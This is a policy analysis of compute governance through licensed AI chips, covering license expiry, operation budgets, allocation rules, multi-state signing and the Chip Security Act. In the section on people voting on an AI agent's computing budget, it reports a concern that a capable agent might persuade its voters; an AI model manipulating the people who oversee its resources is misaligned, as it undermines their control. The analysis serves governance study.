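Licenses can be renewed often without a new review each time. *Resourced Authority* separates a slow process, in which an authority decides what to permit, from a fast one, in which the chip checks its own use against the license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* similarly describes approvals that would normally be automatic but could be refused if, for example, a chip had moved to a prohibited country. An issuer could therefore approve an owner once a quarter and let a machine sign daily licenses until someone withdrew the approval.

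### Saved cycles and expiry dates

The bound of T assumes that chips run all the time, but an owner can save up licenses counted in clock cycles by switching chips off. If the owner of 100,000 chips receives weekly licenses for all of them but leaves half switched off for ten weeks, those 50,000 chips build up 3.5 million chip-days of unused allowance, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Licenses counted in operations are even easier to save up, because the chips can stay on as long as they have no work.

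If licenses were tied to a secure clock, an owner could not save unused computing for later. The issuer would also know the date by which every chip denied renewal would stop. A cycle license limits only how much more work a chip can do, and the owner can do that work this week or next year.

A license that expires after a set time needs a clock that keeps running while the chip has no power and that the owner cannot set back. Clocks can also disagree without tampering. Nvidia warns that a virtual GPU will fail to get a license if its system clock and the license server's differ by more than ten minutes, often because one of them missed a daylight saving change. A chip waiting for repair also uses up license time. For a compute budget, the sensible choice is a license with both an allowance, which limits the work, and an expiry date, which stops the owner from saving unused allowance for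 later. *Resourced Authority* describes such a license.

For chips without a secure clock, Petrie proposes that the issuer require a report, signed by the chip, showing that the owner has used earlier licenses before it grants more. If the issuer allowed one unused license per chip, the owner in the example could stockpile 350,000 chip-days on the idle chips instead of 3.5 million. The firmware lock loses any loaded allowance when the power goes off, so an owner cannot mark a license as used, switch the chip off and keep the allowance for later.

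Nonces do not fully prevent stockpiling, because the embedded lock adds each new license to its remaining allowance. An owner could request ten licenses in a row and run the chip for ten license periods. To prevent this, the issuer would have to limit how many licenses it signed for each owner, or the designers would have to cap the allowance a block can hold.

Stockpiled licenses also matter in disputes over missing chips. Aarne and Petrie worry that a government could report chips as lost and move them to a secret data center. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an issuer might prove it had signed no license for a particular chip, so that other governments would know the chip was not running. They note that this is harder than proving that a license exists. The proof also would not show that the chip was idle until its last license and all its spares had expired, and licenses counted in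 cycles have no fixed expiry date.

### When honest owners lose their licenses

Spare licenses let a chip keep running when it loses its connection, but only some locks preserve them through a power cut. The firmware lock keeps unused licenses in storage, while an embedded lock loses them. If a storm cut both power and communications, the owner of a chip with an embedded lock could not restart it, however many spare licenses it had held.

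Isolated data centers could renew licenses often through the one-way data diodes that Petrie and Aarne suggest. But these diodes would only let data in, and proof of use requires the chip's report to leave the building. An isolated site would therefore need licenses with expiry dates, or someone to carry the reports out.

The issuer may also refuse a license by mistake, and the reserve then sets how long the owner has to get the decision reversed. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal against chip trafficking, shows why the stop itself should be reversible. The proposal has chips answer repeated radio challenges within a time limit, and any time limit will reject some honest answers. An earlier version of the scheme overwrote a chip's key after a failed test, which disabled the chip permanently. If one honest answer in 1,000 fails, that version would permanently disable an honest chip after 1,000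 tests on average.

The newer version issues a short signed lease after each successful test. A chip halts when its lease runs out and resumes when it next passes a test. The system flags a chip as suspicious only if it fails at least nine of its last 1,000 tests. If failures are independent, an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged per 1,000 tests, so a fleet of 100,000 would have roughly one false flag for every 10,000 tests per chip. The proposal leaves policymakers to decide how long a lease lasts and how to respond to a flag.

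If several governments must sign a license, a failure to agree could stop everyone's chips at once. Aarne and Petrie would let some of the signers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules while talks continued. If one signature were enough, a shutdown would be unlikely, but a government could secretly extend the old rules for its own data centers after agreeing to stricter ones.

A grace period after expiry gives honest owners time to notice a problem. NetScaler, which makes network equipment, warns administrators how many days are left each time they log in. When the days run out, some of its products restart and become unlicensed, while others slow to one megabit a second, according to NetScaler's *Scenarios for Flexed or Pooled license expiry and connectivity issues behavior*. For the issuer of a chip license, a grace period at full speed is the same as a longer license. Ten days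 at a tenth of full speed would add only as much computing as one day at full speed, or 100,000 chip-days for 100,000 chips, and would still leave honest owners time to fix the fault.

Long licenses can hurt honest owners as well. When a virtual machine shuts down improperly, Nvidia's license server keeps the machine's license reserved for seven days, so a customer whose machines often crash can run out of licenses. Nvidia's remedy is a shorter license period. A company under a compute quota would have a similar problem with broken chips, because a replacement cannot use a license made for another chip. If licenses lasted three months, each breakdown would tie up the broken chip's share of the quota for 45 days on average.

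### One chip in a large training run

Chips in a large training run exchange results after every step, so one that stops can hold up thousands of others. The operator then has to replace it and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Interruptions are already frequent, averaging almost nine a day in the Meta run on 16,000 chips.

Licensing need not add many more failures. If one renewal in a million failed, 100,000 chips renewing daily would have one failure every ten days. With embedded locks, the same error rate would cause 1,000 failures a day, affecting almost 1,000 different chips. Petrie also acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate work. A three-day reserve would also help with failed renewals, since the controller could retry many times before the reserve ran out, but it would not help if the block itself were faulty.

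### A minimum that nobody can revoke

FlexHEG could soften the effects of expiry by always allowing some computing. Petrie and Aarne describe a minimum set of rules that would let a chip run at reduced speed and that no later update could remove. Petrie and colleagues compare such a minimum to a bill of rights, because it limits what an issuer can do to an owner by refusing a license. It would also keep basic services running through an outage or a mistaken refusal. Aarne and Petrie think a minimum covering most uses other than AI research could make emergency extensions unnecessary, because expiry would no longer be a disaster.

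It is hard to choose how fast unlicensed chips should run. At 10% of full speed, 100,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months. At 1%, they would need about eight years, but a state with a million chips would still need only about nine and a half months, and a hospital with eight chips would have almost no computing power. Petrie and colleagues' alternative is to allow full speed in small clusters with slow outside connections. This would serve the hospital much better, but it would also let a laboratory divide its fleet into small clusters and keep running small experiments, which would undermine a compute budget for research.

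The minimum could instead allow only approved models, but nobody could withdraw that permission if experts later discovered that a model was dangerous. Mistakes in the minimum would be just as permanent. An owner who found a loophole could let the license lapse, refuse every update and keep using it for the life of the chip. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside, and Aarne and Petrie expect that early flexHEG devices would have to do without a minimum. Adding one after years of testing would reduce the risk of a permanent mistake, but until then owners would depend on their reserves and on the issuer renewing their licenses in time.

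## How large should operation budgets be, and who would divide them?

A guaranteed minimum would determine what owners can do without a license. Above that minimum, someone has to decide how much work the licenses allow and who gets them. The right size for a budget depends on whether it caps a single training run, a company's total operations, its research compute or a country's stock of computing power.

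### What each cap leaves open

Take a laboratory with 100,000 chips, each sustaining the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier. In a year, they can do about 12.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the laboratory uses 12 × 10²⁶ of them:

| Use | Operations in a year |
|---|---|
| Final training run | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Experiments, none larger than 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| AI systems that do research | 2 × 10²⁶ |
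| Service to customers | 6 × 10²⁶ |

The figure for customers is realistic for a large developer. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) assume that OpenAI answers 2.5 billion prompts a day at about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations each, or about 7 × 10²⁶ operations a year.

A cap of 10²⁵ operations on any single training run would prohibit only the final run. The laboratory could use the 10²⁶ operations it saved for 100 more experiments of 10²⁴ each, which would raise its research compute from 5 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶.

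A cap of 6 × 10²⁶ operations on the company's total would halve its computing, but the company would choose what to cut. It could stop serving customers and keep its training and research unchanged. It might not even lose the revenue if another company with spare allowance ran the models for a fee.

A cap of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations on research compute restricts the right category of use, but its effect depends on how honestly the laboratory reports its computing. If the laboratory recorded its research systems as service to a customer, it could keep them all running and still use 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations for experiments, so its actual research would fall by a tenth instead of a half.

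A cap on a country's stock of chips limits how fast the country can compute, for any purpose. A country with ten laboratories of this size would have a million chips. The cap would stop it from adding more, but its government could use them all on one project and finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 29 days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats limits on owning hardware as a separate kind of threshold, because the owner can use the same chips to train models or to run them. Aarne and Petrie point out that governments could enforce such a cap by tracking the chip supply chain, without locks on the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests production quotas for chipmakers, like those the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs, and limits on how many chips each buyer may purchase.

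Metered licenses are therefore most useful for capping a company's total compute or its research compute, which nobody can do by counting chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes such quotas as a way to limit how much computing could go into AI progress at any one time.

### Thresholds that trigger duties and thresholds that forbid

Most published compute thresholds apply to single training runs, and those that have become law do not ban larger runs. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a possible systemic risk. Ansari explains that its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The revoked US order required only reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

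Regulators expect thresholds of this kind to rise, so that the duties keep falling on a few leading developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this point about the 10²⁶ threshold, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. A cap meant to hold back dangerous capabilities would instead have to fall. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes an international agency that sets a limit on computing and can lower it as algorithms improve.

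*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest limits. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

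They would also allow groups of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, only in monitored buildings. Sixteen chips at the assumed speed would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small unmonitored cluster could secretly exceed the lower threshold but would struggle to exceed the higher one.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is less clear about its number, mentioning 10²⁵ operations as a possible initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the same figure as a strict cap, though Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers. Their comparison also covers *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and others, both of which would require a license above 10²⁵ and forbid training above 10²⁷.

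The table shows how long the 100,000-chip laboratory would take to reach each threshold.

| Operations in one run | Source | Effect | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | Forbidden | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Duties for the developer | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Scrutiny or a ban | 3 days |
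| 10²⁵ | *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* | License required | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | US order, revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* | Forbidden | 9.5 months |

None of these numbers limits how many runs a company may do in a year. Scher and colleagues would restrict research by law instead, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on their thresholds and adds that if someone created a catastrophically dangerous system, regulators would also have to monitor how models are run. They could look for forbidden uses, including AI research, or check that chips ran only approved models. According to the paper, this would probably be far more costly than never training such a model.

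A regulator budgeting research compute would therefore have no published number to start from. The obvious baseline is what laboratories use now, and measuring that would require a period of metering before any limit took effect.

### From an annual cap to a weekly allowance

Suppose a regulator allows the laboratory 6 × 10²⁶ operations a year, half what it used before. The simplest method would be to divide the total equally among chips and weeks. Each chip would get 1.15 × 10²⁰ operations a week and use them up in 3.3 days.

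That would be a poor arrangement for training, because the whole cluster would stop every week. A run that needed 87 days on 40,000 chips would take about six months. It would be better to give each group of chips an allowance that suits its work:

| Chips | Period | Weekly allowance per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 serving customers | All year | 1.12 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 40,000 training the final model | 12.4 weeks | 2.42 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
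| The same 40,000 doing research | 39.6 weeks | 0.63 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Reserve kept by the regulator | | | 0.3 × 10²⁶ |

The training chips get enough operations to run at full speed all week. The chips that serve customers get 46% of that, which lets them handle about twice the average demand during busy hours. Research gets 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of what it used before.

The final model needs 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations, and the other 0.2 × 10²⁶ covers work the laboratory has to repeat after breakdowns. The Meta run mentioned earlier was interrupted almost nine times a day. If the cluster lost half an hour of work each time, it would spend 18% of its time redoing that work, so an extra fifth is about right.

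It would not cover a run that failed completely. If a flaw ruined the model two-thirds of the way through, the laboratory would have lost 0.67 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the repair allowance and the reserve combined. A regulator who replaced such losses in full would give laboratories a reason to report successful experiments as failures. The regulator could use FlexHEG's operation logs to check whether a laboratory later built on a supposedly ruined model, but not to find out what its researchers had learned from it.

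### Dividing a budget among companies

Two published proposals would create tradable allowances for AI computing, but neither specifically covers research compute. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) would cap the total computing for high-stakes training runs. Bornstein and Bedi would cap the computing used to run finished models, to make AI companies more efficient and reduce their energy use. Both proposals borrow from emissions trading, which is also the best source of experience on how to divide a limited total.

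Suppose five companies used a total of 20 × 10²⁶ operations last year, and the regulator wants to cut that to 10 × 10²⁶. Dividing the new budget in proportion to past use would give each company half of what it used last year. The table compares this with equal shares, in units of 10²⁶ operations.

| Company | Last year's use | Half of past use | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 2 |
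| B | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

The regulator could base budgets on **past use**, which emissions regulators call grandfathering. Bornstein and Bedi write a company's budget as A = γH, where H is its use in a base period and γ is a fraction that shrinks over time. This method preserves the lead of the largest companies and gives nothing to companies founded after the base period. It also rewards waste, because a company that expected the rule could run its chips on pointless work to raise H. The regulator could prevent this by choosing a base period that had already ended, but would then have to rely on the companies' own records. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the US ever set up an independent way to check reported training compute.

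**Equal shares** would cut company A to a quarter of its past use and give company E four times what it needed. A could respond by splitting into four companies on paper. Eight claimants would then each get 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, and A's four would together hold 5 × 10²⁶, more than A would have received under grandfathering. Equal shares therefore work only if the regulator can find out who really owns each company.

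Many emissions schemes instead use benchmarks. For each ton of steel it produces, a steelmaker gets the allowances an efficient plant would need, which favors cleaner producers. Bornstein and Bedi suggest something similar for AI services, where a regulator can measure output. Research has no comparable unit of output. If the regulator used the capability of a laboratory's models as the measure, it would give the most computing to the laboratories it most wanted to slow down. Benchmarks also don't fix the total number of allowances, since a company that produces more gets more of them.

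**Approval by purpose.** The Drug Enforcement Administration sets its quotas by estimating legitimate demand, and a compute regulator could do the same for medicine, weather forecasting or AI safety research. This is the only rule that lets a regulator favor particular kinds of research, but it also relies most heavily on what applicants say, because the same calculations can serve many purposes. Large companies can afford specialists to write applications, and every applicant has a reason to ask for more than it needs. If the regulator cut the next allowance of any company that left some unused, companies would use up the remainder on trivial work.

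**Auction.** Bidders need not describe their research or their past, so they have less to lie about. But an auction favors whoever has the most money, and a rich company could buy allowances just to keep them from its rivals. At $2 an hour per H100, renting enough chips for 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. If allowances cost as much as the computing, half of the 10 × 10²⁶ budget would cost about $700 million. Hoarding would be more expensive if allowances expired at the end of the year, because the buyer would have to pay for new ones.

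**Tradable permits.** Companies can trade allowances after any of these initial divisions. Under equal shares, companies D and E could sell the 2 × 10²⁶ operations they did not need, and A could buy them and return to 4 × 10²⁶. A would end up with the same budget as under grandfathering, but the smaller companies would have been paid. Each license works on only one chip, so a seller could not just hand its licenses to a buyer. The issuer would have to keep accounts, move the allowance from seller to buyer, and sign new licenses for the buyer's chips.

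Christoph adds a safety incentive to trading. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards, and those with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same computing. A developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would need permits for only 10²⁶ operations to do a run of 2 × 10²⁶. But the cap would no longer fix total computing. If every developer earned that multiplier, together they could do twice as much as the regulator had planned.

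Christoph takes encouragement from the EU's carbon market. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by about 47%. A compute regulator could easily make the same early mistake. If the five companies overstated their past use and received 25 × 10²⁶, the cap would exceed their actual use and restrain none of them. The regulator could lower the cap later, but it couldn't undo the research done in the meantime.

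Compute allowances would also be riskier to trade than carbon permits. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so regulators need not care who buys the permits. But if a regulator wants to keep one developer from gaining a massive lead, computing concentrated in one company is more worrying than the same amount spread among many. The regulator would then have to limit how much any one company could hold, and that limit would probably matter more than how the allowances were first divided.

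### A budget set by the people an AI system affects

In *Resourced Authority*, Praphul Chandra, Sujit Gujar and Ganesh Ghalme (2026) propose letting the people affected by an AI agent vote on its computing budget. Their proposal covers agents already in use, such as one that manages a city's electricity grid, but not the research that produces new models.

Each person receives credits that are separate from computing and spends them either to support the agent or to oppose it. To find each side's strength, the system adds the square roots of its contributions and squares the sum. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 credits each and one opponent gives 36. The supporters' strength is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, and the opponent's is 6² = 36. The supporters win by 64 points although they spent 20 credits to the opponent's 36, because the formula favors broad support over a few large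 contributions.

The agent may run only if it has a safety certificate, its support reaches a minimum, and its lead over the opposition is large enough. It needs a larger lead to start than to continue, so that small shifts in opinion do not keep switching it on and off. The agent's operation budget grows with its lead, up to a fixed safety ceiling that support cannot raise. For example, if each point of lead added 10²⁰ operations and the ceiling were 5 × 10²¹, a lead of 64 points would give 6.4 × 10²¹ operations, but the license would allow only 5 × 10²¹.

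The formula depends on a reliable way to tell people apart. If the opponent divided the 36 credits among four false identities, that side's strength would rise to (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)² = 144, and the agent would stop. The paper assumes that some other system prevents this. The hardest problem, according to the paper, is that a capable agent might persuade the people who vote on its budget, and the paper offers no solution to it.

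They also limit the model to agents whose harm is reversible and whose effects fall on an identifiable community. Research on advanced AI meets neither condition, since its effects could reach everyone. A regulator could still borrow the fixed ceiling, so that however the research budget was divided, the companies and officials involved could not increase the total.

### Who should sign the licenses?

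A chip's manufacturer could start issuing licenses soonest, because it already controls the firmware. But it makes money by selling chips, so it has a reason to be generous with licenses. Some of its largest customers also design competing chips, so it may have a reason to treat them unfairly. It could count only the work done on its own chips, so a company that used chips from two manufacturers would have two separate budgets unless someone added them up.

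A national regulator could add up the operation budgets, and courts could review its decisions. Aarne and Petrie consider having the government of the country where a chip operates sign the chip's license. That would suit a domestic budget, but other countries couldn't be sure the government wasn't signing extra licenses for its own projects.

An international budget would require several states to sign together. Scher and colleagues would begin with a council of the United States and China, which could later admit other states. When a license needs k signatures out of n, any k signers can permit it, and any n − k + 1 can block it. Aarne and Petrie give the number needed to block it as n − k, which is one too few.

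States could also have different numbers of votes. For example, the United States and China could have three votes each, and the European Union, India and a group of smaller states could have one each, for a total of nine.

| Votes needed | Who can permit | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 9 | The United States and China, with one other member | The United States alone, China alone, or the other three together |
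| 6 of 9 | The United States and China, or either of them with all three others | The United States or China, with at least one other member |
| 5 of 9 | The United States and China, or either of them with two others | The United States and China, or either of them with two others |

Lowering the requirement from seven votes to six removes each large power's veto and leaves the three smaller members with no way to block a deal between the United States and China. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, since the others could otherwise combine against them. They suggest treating smaller states as one collective signer to give those states a reason to join.

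The best rule depends on whether the signers are more worried about unfair shutdowns or about states exceeding the budget. To prevent an unfair shutdown, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of the major states could be enough, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused. But each state could then sign as many licenses as it liked for its own laboratories, so an international budget would not limit them. Requiring every state to sign would prevent any one of them from exceeding the budget alone, but it would also let any of them shut down everyone's chips.

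States could avoid this choice by treating research separately. Aarne and Petrie think a veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips used for AI research, while chips that served customers kept working under a minimum set of rules. Any one state could then license the chips that serve customers, but research allowances would need every state's signature. This works only if the chips that serve customers cannot do research.

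Signers could also cheat by secretly signing two sets of licenses. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signer's key in a secure processor that numbers or dates everything it signs, so that it could not sign two conflicting versions of the rules. The same processor could block signatures for more operations than the budget allowed.

The unanimity rule for changing the budget also lets the state least worried about the risk decide how strict the limit can be. A state that was doing well under the current budget could refuse to lower it, even if every other signer had seen evidence of danger.

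### What rival states would want from a budget

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of assurance that states might seek. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader continue as long as it does not develop technology that threatens other states' security, for example by making their nuclear deterrents useless.

An operation budget can support a balance-of-power guarantee, but much depends on what it caps. Suppose one state has four million AI chips and its rival has one million. If both accept the same cap on individual training runs, the larger state still has four times as much computing for everything else. Aarne and Petrie warn that it could use this surplus to run AI systems that improve its algorithms. If both accept the same total budget, equal to the smaller state's capacity, the larger state must leave three-quarters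 of its chips idle. If both cut their computing by half, the four-to-one advantage remains. The larger state would presumably prefer equal percentage cuts, while the smaller state would prefer equal totals.

With a mutual veto, the blocs would not have to agree on a formula. Each could disable much of the other's computing by refusing to sign licenses. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use this power often, but they think a state that was falling behind would gain some leverage to demand a slower pace or a share of the technology. They call the veto a less explosive version of a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others, in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

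A meter would do little to support a sovereignty guarantee, because a count of operations does not show whether researchers are working on missile defense or medicine. A leading state would still prefer this kind of guarantee, since it could keep its advantage. Aarne and Petrie think its rivals have good reason to refuse. By the time the leader developed some unforeseen weapon, the rivals would be too far behind to bargain, so they should press for a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have leverage.

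Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine whether states would keep such an agreement. In the model, two blocs each value winning an AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and a bloc that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a risk of catastrophe of about 10% could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement. A rough check gives a similar answer. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth zero, then breaking it is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before counting the risk of catastrophe. A risk of about 11% would make the two choices equal.

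The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If it valued winning at three times the present balance, the risk would have to be about 56%. The model also includes only two options, full compliance and an open race. Under a budget, a state would be more tempted to quietly exceed its quota by a tenth, which would gain it less but be much less likely to provoke a race.

### The power to refuse

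Whoever controls the licenses can use them for other purposes. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a group of states that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, perhaps to force that rival to share its technology. They also describe a worse case, in which a state finds a way to unlock its own chips and then refuses to sign licenses for anyone else's, so that only its rivals lose computing power. Within a country, a government could use licenses to punish a company that criticized it.

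Aarne and Petrie suggest several protections. The locks would go only on specialized AI chips, never on personal devices, and states could write limits on their use into national law. A guaranteed minimum would also protect users from losing everything. They add that governments convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology will seek control of it anyway, and that flexHEG would make this control more open and more widely shared. That may well be true if several states control the lock together, but the defense is weaker if a single government controls it, because that government would gain a new power over its own companies without having to share it.

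A budget makes this power easier to abuse than an on/off switch does, because an issuer can reduce a company's share by adjusting a number, without visibly singling it out as a shutdown would. Under Christoph's scheme, a regulator who raised a company's risk multiplier from 1 to 1.25 would cut its permitted computing by 20%, and the decision would look like a technical judgment about safety. Published formulas and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder to hide. Fixing the formulas years ahead would also leave less room for favoritism, but it would slow the regulator's response when a company became more dangerous.

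## How soon could licensed chips be in use, and who supports or opposes them?

A government cannot use or abuse its power over licenses until enough chips have the lock. In theory, a firmware lock could be installed on chips already in data centers within months. Locks that need new circuits would come into use only as new chips are made and replace the old ones.

### Months for firmware, years for hardware

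Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware lock would take three to six months. In its January 2024 report, CNAS estimated that more secure hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for flexHEG circuits built into the chip. That total includes one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, which is their rough guess. The other 2.7 to 3.9 years are for older chips to stop being useful in the most advanced AI development, a figure based on work by the research institute Epoch AI.

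The table shows what these estimates would mean if manufacturers started in December 2026.

| Type of lock | Development | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 3 to 6 months | No estimate | First versions by mid-2027 |
| More secure hardware (CNAS) | 18 months to 4 years | About 4 years | In wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 |
| FlexHEG circuits in the chip | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | Old chips displaced between mid-2030 and late 2034 |

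The estimates date from 2024 and 2025, and the starting date has since slipped. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. A year later, Ansari found no working prototype of on-chip metering. Many of those data centers will therefore open with chips that have no lock.

The firmware estimate covers only the engineering. It excludes the independent testing Petrie wanted, choosing an issuer, and getting owners to install the update. An owner who expects a quota has good reason to keep the old firmware. A manufacturer could require the update for repairs or technical support, but that would have little effect on a smuggler.

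Adding parts to existing chips would take longer than changing their firmware but less time than designing new chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that some server trays have spare slots where a guarantee processor might fit, and that Nvidia already lets other companies' devices read its chips' memory directly. They think such additions could matter most in countries that cannot buy the newest chips. But an owner could separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one, so it would probably need a secure enclosure.

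### Why chips already sold weaken a budget

If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, every new chip had a meter and no old chip retired, unmetered chips would provide an eighth of the total after three years. Licenses would limit only the metered chips. If they let those chips run half the time, the unmetered ones would do 22% of all the work. That share would rise to 59% if the metered chips could run only a tenth of the time.

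The flexHEG timetable has the same difficulty. Old chips become useless for leading work because developers keep buying far more powerful ones, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that this would take longer if growth slowed. A strict budget is meant to slow growth, so it would keep old chips useful for longer.

A laboratory could get around a compute budget with a fairly small number of hidden chips. The laboratory in the earlier example had 100,000 licensed chips and a budget of 6 × 10²⁶ operations a year. With another 50,000 unmetered chips of the same speed, it could do twice the permitted work. To do the same with older A100s, it would need about 150,000 of them, assuming they averaged 40% of their 16-bit peak. Old chips are better suited to many small experiments than to one very large training run, so they would most undermine a budget for research.

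A regulator could try to register old chips and inspect the buildings that house them, but some of the chips are already missing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nobody knows exactly how many chips are missing, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

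### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main US proposal for security features on AI chips, the Chip Security Act, covers where chips are but not how much they compute. Reuters reported that in spring 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, planned a bill telling regulators to track exported chips and to stop those without proper export authorization from starting up. The Chip Security Act followed in May 2025, with Foster as a cosponsor. A House committee later approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

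In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding the Act to the annual defense bill. The text in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data center AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism must help show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It could be any of the following:

- inspections or inventories at the approved site;
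- regular statements from a trusted company that it can account for every chip;
- location checks;
- another method, or a combination, that Commerce finds convincing.

None of these would stop a chip from working. The Act also says that it does not direct Commerce to require features that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places.) An operating license is such a feature. A meter that only reported its readings might not be, but the Act doesn't require one.

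This wording is weaker than a ban because it states only that the Act does not order Commerce to require kill switches. A separate line preserves the department's other enforcement powers. Within two years, Commerce would also have to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and it could require stronger mechanisms up to two years after completing that study. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill as similarly delaying throttling and telemetry until after a feasibility study. If the Act became law in December 2026, further requirements might not arrive until the end of 2030.

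The study could still help designers of licensed chips because it must estimate what defeating each protection at scale would cost. That estimate is missing from the debate over physical attacks by states.

Even a stronger Act would do little to enforce a research budget. The June text exempts every chip inside the United States, so it would not affect American laboratories' domestic data centers. It would apply to a chip already abroad only if someone exported it again or transferred it within the foreign country where it is located.

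The Act also has weaknesses as a tracking law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so smugglers could prepare for them. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes such a case, in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Rehman also criticizes the long deadlines. The June text gives Commerce two years to study further requirements, while a version introduced earlier in the U.S. Congress gave it one.

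CSET cautiously favors location checks. It concludes that they could give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a price that is significant but feasible. It recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads, and warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention.

The Act is close to becoming law, but its final wording was not public on December 4, 2026. The day before, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding it to the defense bill for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

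Foster has returned to the idea of a lock and plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This would be much closer to offline licensing, although the description suggests an on/off switch and doesn't mention a limit on operations.

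### What chipmakers and China object to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review, in a November 12 interview summarized by Newsroom America, that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

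The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, says that Nvidia had already called software location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that working prototypes run on the H100. Trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before the law takes effect, and the Fund replies that this requires deploying it first. That is a good answer for location checks, which mostly use functions the chips already have and produce a false lead when they fail. The same argument would be a poor one for a lock, because its failure can stop a data center.

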